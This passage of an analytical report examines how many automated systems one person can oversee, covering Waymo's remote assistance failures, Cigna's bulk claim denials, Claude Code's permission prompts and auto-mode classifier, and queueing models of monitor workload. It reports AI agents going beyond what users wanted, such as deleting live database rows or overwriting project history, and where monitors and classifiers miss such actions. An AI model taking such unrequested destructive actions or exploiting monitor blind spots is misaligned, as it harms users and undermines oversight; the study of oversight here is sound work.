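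Zoox describes the most useful safeguard, which is to change the supervision ratio with the workload. It tracks utilisation across its centres throughout the day. When staff are stretched, it can call in more people, move sessions to another centre or reduce the number of robotaxis available to customers. Zoox does not say what level of utilisation triggers these changes.

### The school bus in Austin

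On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. Three other cars drove past the bus. The Waymo car then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed before an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and another car followed it. There was no crash. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, describes the incident in a preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

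In this case, the Waymo car behaved correctly until a person intervened. It was the first vehicle to stop, and five human drivers broke the same law within moments, so the car was arguably more careful than the drivers around it. The agent Waymo had assigned to resolve this kind of doubt made the mistake.

All seven companies had assured Markey that their vehicles would not follow dangerous advice. His office argues that the Austin case casts doubt on this, and it does, although the assurance is more believable for some kinds of advice than for others. If an agent suggests a path that a cyclist is about to enter, the car's sensors can detect the cyclist, and Waymo has published a video of a car waiting in this situation. Motional gives the similar example of an object in the planned path. In Austin, the software couldn't tell whether a bus had its signals on and the agent supplied the answer,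 so the car had little basis for rejecting a wrong one.

Markey's office also asks whether the agent had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered an outdated picture. Neither seems likely to be the explanation. The agent worked in Michigan, not in the Philippines, where Waymo's agents hold local licences. Waymo's typical delay to its American centres is 150 milliseconds, and the bus was standing still. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause, but the agent may have had a poor view, misread the question or answered too quickly.

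Waymo had already tried to fix the problem before the January case. In December 2025, it announced a recall to update the software of 3,067 vehicles, after Texas officials counted at least 19 illegal passes of school buses since the start of the school year, according to Reuters' *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). The NTSB describes an agent's involvement only in the January case. If a car fails to recognise a bus at all, the failure won't prompt a question to an agent, and under Waymo's arrangement nobody is watching the car to notice the error.

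### The San Francisco power cut

A staffing ratio based on an ordinary day relies on cars needing help at different times. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many of Waymo's cars needed help at the same time.

Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but the software sometimes sends an agent a request to confirm that it is safe to cross. In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo said that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day. It acknowledged that a "concentrated spike" in requests had created a backlog and that slow replies had added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced the requests out of caution when it was starting out, and was now adapting them to its larger fleet.

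Waymo at first treated the number of stalled cars as confidential, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026), which covered a hearing on 9 January. Three weeks later, Waymo (2026) gave the California Public Utilities Commission a fuller account. Some lights had failed by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble until about 5 pm, when requests rose well above their usual volume. Waymo suspended the service at about 5.55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its vehicles spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes.

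Some accounts confuse the number of stops with the number of vehicles. Both SFCTA (2026), the city's transport planning agency, and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) refer to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. There were only 829 in the area, so the figure must be the number of stops, an average of nearly two per vehicle. More than 96 per cent of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the vehicle in the rest. Waymo adds that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic.

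Most stops eventually resolved themselves, but even a few can do a lot of harm in an emergency. SFCTA reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times, and one waited on hold for 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

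Waymo's explanation of the backlog is incomplete. If each of the 7,000 crossings had produced one request that took an agent 20 seconds, 70 agents could have answered them all in about 33 minutes. (Seventy is the February figure, and Waymo has not published the number on duty that evening.) That workload would have been manageable over several hours. Either the requests came in very tight bunches, the answers took much longer than usual, cars sent repeated requests, or only a few agents held the right certificate. Waymo mentions only the bunching. More staff would help in most of these cases, but if too few agents held the certificate, it would be cheaper to train the existing staff.

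The harm also depended on what the cars did while they waited. In its letter to Markey, Waymo emphasised that its software keeps driving and usually resolves the problem before an agent responds. Its filing to the regulator describes other requests, for which the car waits until an agent responds. At a dark junction, the car therefore stood in the road, which shifted the risk onto everyone behind it. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who writes on automated driving, had already raised this problem. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he argues that the industry's definition of a safe fallback needs a minimum standard, and that a system qualifies as highly automated if it keeps moving safely or reaches such a fallback while it waits.

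Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. It can also mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", as Chinmay Jain, a product director at the company, told a city hearing in March 2026 (quoted by the television reporter Wang, 2026, in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). This removes the human check during a blackout, which should prevent the same queue from forming again and is sensible if the software handles dark signals as well as Waymo believes. A flood or an earthquake would raise different questions, which cars could again send all at once.

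Jain also said that Waymo can increase remote assistance to meet demand. Its representatives did not tell the hearing how many extra people it had hired for surges. Myrna Melgar, who chaired the hearing, called the support system "adequate for the day-to-day" but not for a disaster, and the events of December support her assessment.

### Larger fleets and proposed rules

*Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026) reports that Waymo had around 4,000 to 4,500 vehicles by October 2026. The company operated in 15 American metropolitan areas. If it still had 70 agents on duty, the ratio would have risen to between 57 and 64 vehicles per agent. Keeping the ratio at 43 would have required between 93 and 105 agents. A higher ratio could be safe if the cars need help less often, as Waymo expects. But new cities may also bring new problems, and The Star's *Waymo is growing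 faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that the cars keep encountering situations they have no script for.

American lawmakers have proposed several rules, mostly about matters other than workload. In March 2026, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) promised a bill with standards for remote staff's location, qualifications and connection delay, and for what companies must report. The announcement included no limit on vehicles per person. Rules on location and connection delay would probably have changed little in Austin, where the agent was in Michigan, or in San Francisco, where the long delay was in the queue.

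Better reporting could help more. Markey's AV Safety Data Act, introduced in January 2026, would make companies report unplanned stoppages. In its routine reports to California, Waymo still claims that such data is confidential. A House bill from July 2026, described in ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026), would set national standards to keep driverless vehicles from getting in the way of emergency crews. California already has a law that, from July 2026, requires companies to let emergency workers reach a human operator by phone within 30 seconds.

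A revised bill in Washington, DC, dated 9 November 2026, would let the city's Department of For-Hire Vehicles set the ratio of remote operators to vehicles and limit the operators' hours, according to Rogers (2026) in *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers' Right to Organize*. It would also cap each company's fleet at 200 vehicles. At Waymo's February ratio, a fleet of that size would have about five people on duty. If they served only Washington, a power cut there could overwhelm them even faster than a power cut overwhelmed Waymo's shared pool, so the department would have to decide whether to set the ratio for a normal evening or for a blackout. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bipartisan draft described in FreightWaves' *2026 AV bill a game changer for heavy trucking* (2026), would override state restrictions on autonomous vehicles and could take that decision away from the department.

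## What happens when one person approves automated decisions in bulk?

Waymo's remote staff answer one car at a time, but in many offices a person signs off on a queue of decisions that software has already made. No decision takes effect without a signature, so the signer can in principle stop every error, but whether they do depends on how long they spend on each decision and how much of the case they can see.

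### Cigna's claim denials

In many American states, an insurer's doctor must review a claim before the insurer can reject it on medical grounds. In 2023, ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported that doctors at Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, were signing such rejections in batches without opening the patients' files. The reporters relied on internal company records and interviews with former employees, some of them anonymous.

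Cigna's system is called PXDX, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". Software compares each claim with a list of the tests and treatments that Cigna accepts for particular illnesses, and marks the claim for denial if the procedure doesn't match the diagnosis. The marked claims go to a medical director, who signs them electronically. One former Cigna doctor said, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 ..."

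Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One medical director signed 121,000 denials in two months, which would take 40 hours at that average speed. At one minute per claim, those denials would have taken about 2,000 hours, or a year of full-time work.

At an ordinary reading speed of 240 words a minute, a person reads about five words in 1.2 seconds. Because that time is an average, a few claims could have been reviewed carefully, but two minutes spent on one claim would use up all the time available for a hundred. A doctor working at this pace might notice that a whole batch looked odd, but could not judge whether a particular patient had needed a test. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician whose team built the system, told the reporters that PXDX cases were "not reviewed by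 a doc or nurse or anything like that".

Doctors who read every file might have upheld most of the denials, so the speed alone doesn't show how many were wrong. But one case shows the kind of mistake that reading would catch. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, had bone pain, and his doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency. A blood test confirmed it, but Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill, calling the test "not medically necessary". When van Terheyden appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer read the file and overturned the decision seven months after the test.

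Cigna estimated that only 5 per cent of people would appeal a PXDX denial, which would be about 15,000 of the 300,000. The company sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared their cases. As at the company behind Brenda, managers could see speed far more easily than mistakes.

Reviewing the claims properly would also have removed much of the reason for denying them. Former executives said that processing a denial in the usual way, with a nurse and then a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay small claims without looking at them. In 2014, Cigna added a test of the nervous system to the list, expecting to deny 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. If the executives' figure is right, reviewing each claim would have cost more than denying it saved.

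Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created PXDX to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that it was "incorrect" to say the process let doctors reject claims without examining them. It also pointed out that the reviews happen after treatment, so they don't prevent anyone from receiving care. Cigna's stated purpose for PXDX does not contradict the reporting, because the same list could well speed up payments and also produce denials. Cigna did not answer detailed questions about a company spreadsheet that listed PXDX cases by doctor, and former Cigna doctors said those figures were denials. In July 2023, patients filed a proposed class action over the system, *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, in a federal court in California. The judge dismissed part of the case in March 2025 and let the rest proceed.

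### AI agents that ask for permission

Cigna's records show how quickly doctors signed, but not their hit rate. Anthropic has tried to measure the hit rate of people who use Claude Code, its AI agent for programmers. Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked its user for permission before running a command or changing a file.

To check such a request properly, the user has to work out what the command does, which files or machines it will affect, and whether the task requires it, but approving it takes one keystroke. Almost every request is harmless, so a user who approves without reading finishes sooner and rarely suffers for it. After dozens of requests, pressing the key becomes a habit, which is how approval fatigue develops. Mitchell and colleagues add that the user must remember the agent's plan and its earlier actions while judging each new one, and that current interfaces don't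 help with this.

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the share of requests that users accept at 93 per cent. By August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put it at 97 per cent. These figures suggest fatigue but don't prove it, since a careful user would also approve most requests if most were safe. But users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code showed them before starting a task. They may read plans more closely than commands, but they can also reject a safe plan because they want something else.

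To find out whether people were reading, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. (The command never ran.) They also gave the same commands to a classifier, an AI model that decides whether to allow or block an action. The published totals yield this breakdown:

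| | Tester blocked it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers' hit rate was 13.6 per cent and the classifier's was 89 per cent. The bottom rows show that testers also rarely caught what the classifier missed. They blocked only six of the 116 commands it allowed, so using both checks together would have raised the hit rate from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

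Testers caught about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. This drop fits approval fatigue. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who reached 50 requests may have been quicker to approve from the start. Even early in a session, testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands, so fatigue within the session can't explain most of the failures.

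Real users might do better than the testers, who had no code of their own to lose and may have assumed that nothing in the test environment could do any damage. Anthropic was also testing its own product. Still, a hit rate of 13.6 per cent would have to rise a lot before manual approval became a good safeguard.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleted rows in a live database, occurred in 6.3 per cent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those that used the classifier. This comparison is weaker than the experiment because users chose their own settings, and their choice may have depended on the task. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, which are presumably much riskier than ordinary ones.

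### From approving to interrupting

Many users had stopped approving each step before Anthropic changed the default. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off, and 62 per cent of users had at some point bypassed the checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

Users of AI agents approve actions automatically more often as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes this shift as gradual and interprets it as a steady accumulation of trust. The security newsletter Resilient Cyber, discussing the study in *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions approve everything automatically in about 20 per cent of them, and that the share is above 40 per cent by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent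 for new users, according to Blockchain News's report on the same research.

For these users, the agent carries on without waiting for approval unless they step in. Experienced users may interrupt more often because they have learned where the agent goes wrong and now concentrate on those places. That would be a sensible use of attention, but they may also interrupt just to add a detail or change the task. Nobody can interrupt an action that takes half a second, and a person who watches five agents this way will miss things that happen in the other four windows while reading one.

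### Should the prompts go?

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. Users can still choose manual mode. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, it requires their approval for most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network.

In auto mode, the classifier makes most of the approval decisions. Low-risk actions, such as reading files or editing them within the project, go ahead without its review. For other actions, the classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed action, but not the agent's explanations, because a persuasive explanation could lead it to approve something dangerous. A fast first pass errs on the side of blocking, and a slower second pass re-examines the actions it flagged. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer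 way to do the task. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

The second pass makes the tool less annoying but somewhat less safe. In tests Anthropic published in March, it cut the false alarm rate from 8.5 to 0.4 per cent on 10,000 real actions. But the share of dangerous actions that got through rose from 6.6 to 17 per cent on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. The 17 per cent figure is imprecise because it represents only about nine misses, and it is older than the 89 per cent figure from the experiment, which used obviously dangerous commands.

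In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as one the user had agreed to. For example, one user asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. The user would have known that it wasn't, so a person has an advantage over the classifier on this kind of question, provided they read the approval request.

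Supporters of automatic limits argue that most people don't review each request carefully. Vorwerck (2026) writes in *Running auto mode in production*, Anthropic's collection of customer stories, that checking every command becomes the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel. The payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because tired engineers were starting to turn off the checks altogether. Anthropic employees told the programmer Simon Willison that almost everyone at the company uses it. Anthropic has a commercial interest in auto mode, since it reports that business customers who use it complete about 25 per cent more code changes.

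*Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026) proposes that people write the rules and judge overall plans, while software checks individual commands. It cites *Habituation at the Gate*, a study of more than 11,000 reviews of AI agents' code, in which approval rates rose by 14.5 percentage points over time and reviewers wrote 22 per cent fewer comments. Better code could explain some of that change. The article treats the 39 per cent rejection rate for plans as evidence that people judge plans well, but Anthropic did not plant any dangerous plans to test whether people would notice them.

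The main argument for keeping approvals is that they may be the last chance to stop an irreversible action. Mitchell and colleagues argue that a person has to assess an agent's work while it runs, because prior tests can't cover every sequence of actions and reviewing the output afterwards misses some errors. But they are just as critical of the current prompts. They want developers to interrupt users at carefully chosen points and help them understand what the agent is doing, and they want deployers to rotate staff and train them to recognise fatigue.

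Anthropic does not recommend auto mode for everything. In March, it wrote that the classifier was "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully, and in August it still advised users to check high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves. The evidence supports leaving routine actions to a classifier and high-stakes ones to a person. Routine prompts add very little protection and train people to ignore the important ones, so a deployer loses little by removing them if a tested classifier takes their place. But it is worth a minute of someone's attention before an agent deletes a live database. The low hit rate at the start of the testers' sessions suggests that people won't check a request just because requests are rare, so the request should also explain what would be lost and give them time to check.

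### More output than people can read

Fewer prompts also let one person run more agents, whose results someone then has to review. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August 2026 Anthropic's interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Even for non-technical staff, reading everything their agents wrote would take half the working week. Checking it would take longer, because a reader also has to look up facts and consider what the agent left out.

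People who read each decision may not judge it independently either. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, reports an experiment in which 50 data analysts followed their agent's randomly assigned preference in 86 per cent of analytical decisions, although both options were defensible.

At Anthropic, waiting for human input accounts for 80 per cent of the elapsed time in Claude sessions, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'*. The company's researchers conclude that human attention limits how much the agents produce. In a blog post, *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, the software engineer Hochstein (2026) points out that the study never discusses whether keeping the agents busy matters to the business. The objection is a good one, because an idle agent costs much less than an idle employee, and some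 of the waiting may be time that people spend reading. A manager who treats all of it as waste will pressure employees to approve faster, much as Cigna's scorecards pressured its doctors.

Anthropic's employees have responded by using agents to keep track of other agents. The researchers call this "meta-work", which includes monitoring chains of agents and building tools that show what the agents are doing. Meta-work has risen from 10 to 22 per cent of employees' interactive Claude sessions. The tools can direct a person to the output that most needs reading, but they have the same blind spot as the warning algorithms in call centres. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) write that groups of agents can fail when oversight becomes overloaded faster than people can intervene.

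Microsoft's 2025 Work Trend Index, an annual report on office work, suggests that managers set a "human-agent ratio" by deciding how many AI agents a task needs and how many people should guide them. The aim is to balance human oversight against the agents' efficiency. The proposal doesn't include a tested limit on how many agents one person can oversee.

Anthropic's six-to-one ratio was measured in an office, but it compares agent hours to employee hours. For an employee who works 40 hours a week, it means 240 agent hours. If the agents run only during office hours, each employee has an average of six running at once. If they run evenly day and night all week, the average is 1.4, and most of their work happens while the employee is away.

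## How is the number of systems per person calculated?

A deployer can start with fan-out, an estimate from robotics research of how many agents one person can keep up with. It is easy to calculate but usually too high, because it leaves out the time systems spend waiting for a busy monitor.

The calculations below all use the example of a company whose bots can each work alone for 30 minutes before needing 2 minutes of a monitor's time.

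### Fan-out

Olsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, define neglect time as how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person needs to get it working properly again. One bot in the example takes 2 minutes out of every 32, or a sixteenth of the monitor's time, so one monitor can serve 16:

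fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time
= neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1
= 30 ÷ 2 + 1 = 16

The "plus one" is the bot that the monitor has just helped. While that bot works alone for the next 30 minutes, the monitor has time to help 15 others.

Neglect time depends on the deployer's standards as well as on the software. If the company decided that its bots needed attention after 10 minutes instead of 30, fan-out would fall to 6. People who distrust a robot also step in sooner, which shortens neglect time. Olsen and Goodrich point out that slowing a robot down lengthens neglect time, which raises fan-out but may get less done. Many deployers of AI agents keep neglect time short. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems in which 68 per cent ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened.

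Interaction time is harder to measure, because much of it is thinking. The person has to choose which robot to help, catch up on its situation, plan what to do and give the instruction. Choosing and catching up take longer when there are more robots, so Olsen and Goodrich write that their equation "does not tell the whole story". They suspect that catching up limits fan-out more than anything else. If catching up added 30 seconds to each intervention in the example, fan-out would drop from 16 to 13.

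Software can choose what the monitor looks at, but it may choose badly. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a guard watching security cameras. If the screen shows each camera in turn, the guard can miss a quick break-in on another one. If it shows the camera with the most movement, the guard may see only waving trees on a windy night. Warning algorithms in call centres work like the second method and can fail in the same way.

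In experiments, people usually reached their limit well below 16. *Fan-out* (Olsen and Wood) tested the equation with simulated robots that searched an area. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (Becker, Ertel and McLurkin, 2014) reports that the benefit of adding robots levelled off at about eight, although Olsen and Wood expected the number to depend heavily on the task. In *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), six professional pilots kept track of 5 to 10 simulated drones, but mostly reacted to alerts when they had more.

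The equation applies only to systems that need attention one at a time. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023) reports that one person commanded 174 air and ground vehicles in a military exercise in November 2021. The operator gave high-level orders, which the software translated into instructions for each vehicle. This shows that one person can direct a very large group, but not that one person can check what each vehicle is doing. Similarly, a monitor could correct a faulty refund rule for all of a company's bots at once, but would still need to read the affected conversations one by one.

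### Adding the time spent waiting

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added waiting time to the equation. A drone may wait in a queue while its operator helps another one, or it may wait because the operator has not noticed that it needs help. Both kinds of delay go below the line:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

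If each bot in the example waited 3 minutes before the monitor turned to it, fan-out would be 30 ÷ (2 + 3) + 1 = 7.

To measure these delays, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people each supervise four simulated drones on a bombing mission in two half-hour sessions. Most had military or flying experience. Each person used one of four versions of the software, which ranged from a plain table of the schedule to a system that armed and fired the weapons unless the operator objected within 30 seconds.

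Unnoticed problems caused far more delay than queues. The average wait was 264 seconds when operators had not realised that a drone needed them and 35 seconds when they were busy with another drone. Including the waits lowered the estimated capacity by 36 per cent for the most automated version of the software and by up to 67 per cent for the others. Another version highlighted upcoming busy periods and suggested changes to avoid them, but its users became so absorbed in adjusting the schedule that they lost track of the drones.

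These percentages are imprecise because there were only three people per version. Everyone supervised exactly four drones, so the capacities were calculated from the measured times, not tested by adding drones. The imbalance between the two kinds of delay is still a reason for caution when planning staffing from a log of requests, because the log doesn't show how long a system waited if it sent no request.

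### A queue for one monitor

Queueing theory can be used to estimate the waiting time when every bot asks for help. Ten bots that each send a request every 30 minutes produce 20 requests an hour. At two minutes each, these take 40 minutes, so the monitor's utilisation is 67 per cent. If the requests came at regular intervals, no bot would have to wait. But when they come at random, several may arrive together after a quiet period, and the monitor can't use the quiet period to work ahead.

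In the simplest model, one monitor answers requests in order. They arrive at random, and most are short but a few take much longer than 2 minutes. The mean wait before the monitor starts on a request is then:

mean wait = interaction time × utilisation ÷ (1 − utilisation)

For ten bots, this is 2 × 0.667 ÷ 0.333, or 4 minutes. The last column of the table comes from a variant of the model, explained below.

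| Bots | Utilisation | Mean wait | Requests that wait over 10 minutes | Mean wait if bots stop while waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 1 minute | 1% | 0.6 minutes |
| 10 | 67% | 4 minutes | 13% | 1.9 minutes |
| 12 | 80% | 8 minutes | 29% | 2.8 minutes |
| 14 | 93% | 28 minutes | 67% | 3.9 minutes |

As bots are added, the wait grows slowly at first and then very fast. Going from 5 bots to 10 adds 3 minutes, while going from 12 to 14 adds 20. With 15 bots, requests would create 30 minutes of work every 30 minutes, and the queue would keep growing. The original fan-out of 16 is therefore past the limit and would work only if the bots' requests never overlapped.

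The simple model assumes requests come from an unlimited pool, so a long queue does not reduce the number of new ones. This overstates the wait if bots stop working until someone helps them, because a bot already waiting can't send another request. The last column corrects for this. The difference is greatest near the limit, where the mean wait with 14 bots falls from 28 minutes to about 4, but waits are shorter partly because bots are standing idle. The correction suits a driverless car that stops until it gets an answer. The simple formula better describes claims software that sets a difficult case aside and starts the next, because it keeps adding to the queue.

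The number of bots one monitor can safely oversee depends on how long a case can wait. By the simple formula, a company that wants at most 5 per cent of requests to wait over ten minutes can give each monitor 7 bots. If the limit is an hour instead, it can assign 13. Even 5 bots are too many if a refund goes out after 60 seconds unless someone stops it, because nearly a quarter of requests would wait longer than that.

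Leaving some slack prevents long waits and can also help the monitor perform well. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which people's performance fell significantly once they were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. A monitor with 10 bots is just below that level, and an eleventh would put them above it.

The calculated waits can also be put back into Cummings and Mitchell's equation. With ten bots, the average wait is 4 minutes, which gives a fan-out of only 6, so ten is too many. With five bots, the average wait is 1 minute, which gives a fan-out of 11, so the monitor could take more. The assigned and calculated numbers match at 8 bots, half the original estimate. This calculation still assumes that the monitor notices every request immediately.

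### Shared queues and simultaneous failures

Suppose the company has 30 bots and three monitors. If each monitor looks after ten bots, the mean wait is 4 minutes. If all three answer requests from a single queue, the mean wait falls to about 0.9 minutes, although they do the same amount of work. This is because a request in a shared queue waits only if all three monitors are busy, whereas with separate queues requests can pile up for one monitor while another is idle.

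With a shared queue, however, each monitor may have to help any of 30 bots and will know each one less well. If this lengthened the average intervention from 2 minutes to 2.5, the wait in the queue would rise to about 3.5 minutes, removing most of the benefit of sharing. Sharing works best when the bots are alike and the software quickly shows what each one has been doing. Rules about who may answer which request, such as Waymo's certificates, also reduce the benefit.

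All these calculations assume that bots need help independently of one another. A faulty software update or an outage at a supplier can stop many at once, as the San Francisco power cut did with Waymo's cars. If ten bots fail together and the monitor spends 2 minutes on each in turn, the last one waits 18 minutes and the average wait is 9. The incident adds about 4 percentage points to the monitor's utilisation over an eight-hour shift, so a manager who looks at daily averages could miss it.

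A shared queue helps when only some of the bots fail. If ten of the 30 stop, the three monitors reach the last one after 6 minutes. If all 30 stop, the last one again waits 18 minutes, because each monitor still has ten failures to handle. In that case, a single command that pauses or repairs all the bots would help more than a fourth monitor, who would cut the longest wait only to 14 minutes.

### When nobody can answer in time

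A deployer also has to decide what happens to a request that waits too long. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026), a proposed design for controlling AI agents, requires a time limit for every type of escalation, based on how long the action can still be undone without mounting costs. Besanson argues that escalation without a limit is "deferred autonomy" rather than human oversight. If no monitor can respond in time, the system refuses the action, whereas under the time-window arrangement a refund goes ahead if the monitor does nothing.

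In Besanson's example, an AI agent prepares a purchase order for €50,000 or more. The system holds the order for up to 600 seconds while a manager approves, rejects or changes it. If the manager changes it, the system checks the new version against the rules again. If the time runs out, the order does not go through.

Besanson treats escalation as ineffective if the mean wait exceeds the time limit. This test is too lenient, because many requests wait much longer than the mean. With ten bots and a ten-minute limit, the mean wait is 4 minutes, but the monitor would still fail to reach about 5 per cent of requests in time. This is lower than the 13 per cent shown in the table as waiting over ten minutes, because refused requests leave the queue and so shorten it for the others. With 14 bots, the system would refuse about 12 per cent of requests before anyone had looked at them.

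The rule prevents automatic approval when a monitor is overloaded. It also makes understaffing visible, since refused orders annoy people inside the company who can complain. But the rule only works when refusal is safe, and sometimes it isn't. A company can usually resubmit a purchase order, but a car that stops at a dark junction blocks the road, and a patient may need the treatment that an insurer's software is withholding.

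If too many requests time out, Besanson suggests adding monitors, blocking some types of action outright or tightening the rule so that cases escalate earlier. Earlier escalation could leave more time for each decision, but Besanson also says that a tighter rule sends more cases to the monitors and lengthens the queue, so even more requests could time out.

Another option is to design the agent to avoid actions that need approval. For a lone monitor with ten bots, this would shorten waits less than adding a second monitor. Halving the requests would cut the mean wait from 4 minutes to 1, while a second monitor sharing the queue would cut it to 15 seconds. Besanson argues that an overloaded deployment gains more from halving its escalations through agent design than from hiring, which may be true of cost, and of large teams, where one more person makes little difference.

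### How much work the AI sends to people

The number of requests depends on how often the AI fails. *Learning When to Automate* (Montanari, Scarsini and Perchet, 2026) models a chatbot that passes every task it can't solve to one human. For each type of task, the model multiplies the arrival rate by the chatbot's failure rate and by the time a person needs. The total across all types must not exceed the time the person has, even when the chatbot has as much computing power as it can use.

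Suppose a chatbot receives 60 questions an hour, fails on 20 per cent of them and needs 2 minutes of human time for each failure. One monitor then has 24 minutes of work an hour, a utilisation of 40 per cent, and the mean wait is about 1.3 minutes. If a new product raises the failure rate to 40 per cent, utilisation doubles to 80 per cent but the mean wait rises to 8 minutes. A company that sets its supervision ratio during a quiet month could therefore be badly understaffed after a small change in its business.

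Two AI systems with the same failure rate can still need very different amounts of human review, because one may be better at indicating which of its answers are doubtful. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, tested this with 16 AI systems and 750 questions about patient records, such as whether a patient in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system gave an answer and a confidence level. READY, their evaluation method, accepts answers above a chosen level of confidence and sends the rest to a clinician. The reliability of the whole arrangement is then:

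reliability = share accepted × accuracy of accepted answers + share reviewed × reviewers' success rate

The method picks the cheapest confidence level that meets a target on one set of cases, then tests it on another set. The level passes only if the lower end of the margin of error in that test reaches the target.

Two of the systems, GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5, were almost equally accurate when working alone, at 72.8 and 72.5 per cent. To reach a reliability target of 76 per cent, people had to review 39.2 per cent of GPT-5.4's answers but only 29.6 per cent of Sonnet 5's. Over 1,000 cases, GPT-5.4 would require 96 more reviews, which would take clinicians 16 more hours if we assume ten minutes per review.

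In a simplified example of how this can happen, two agents each answer 100 questions and get 73 right. Each sends its 30 least confident answers to reviewers, who get 90 per cent of them right, or 27. The first agent's 30 include 20 of its 27 errors, so 63 of the 70 accepted answers are correct and the final total is 63 + 27 = 90. The second agent's confidence is only weakly related to its accuracy, so its 30 include only 8 errors. Nineteen errors remain among its accepted answers, and the total is 51 + 27 = 78. Both agents create the same workload, but review adds 17 correct answers for the first and only 5 for the second.

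The reviewers' success rate in such a calculation is often an assumption. Chatrath and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a deployer also report the lowest success rate at which the arrangement still meets its target. They warn that the rate may change with the rule for sending cases to reviewers, since a more selective rule may send them harder cases. The rate could also change with workload, which a calculation using a single fixed rate cannot show.

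### What the formulas leave out

Fan-out and the queue formulas show whether a monitor can get to a case in time. They assume that a monitor who looks at a case will see the fault. Some models of review state this assumption explicitly. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026), which presents a method for choosing which cases people should check, treats reviewers as always correct in order to study the effects of the threshold and the review budget separately.

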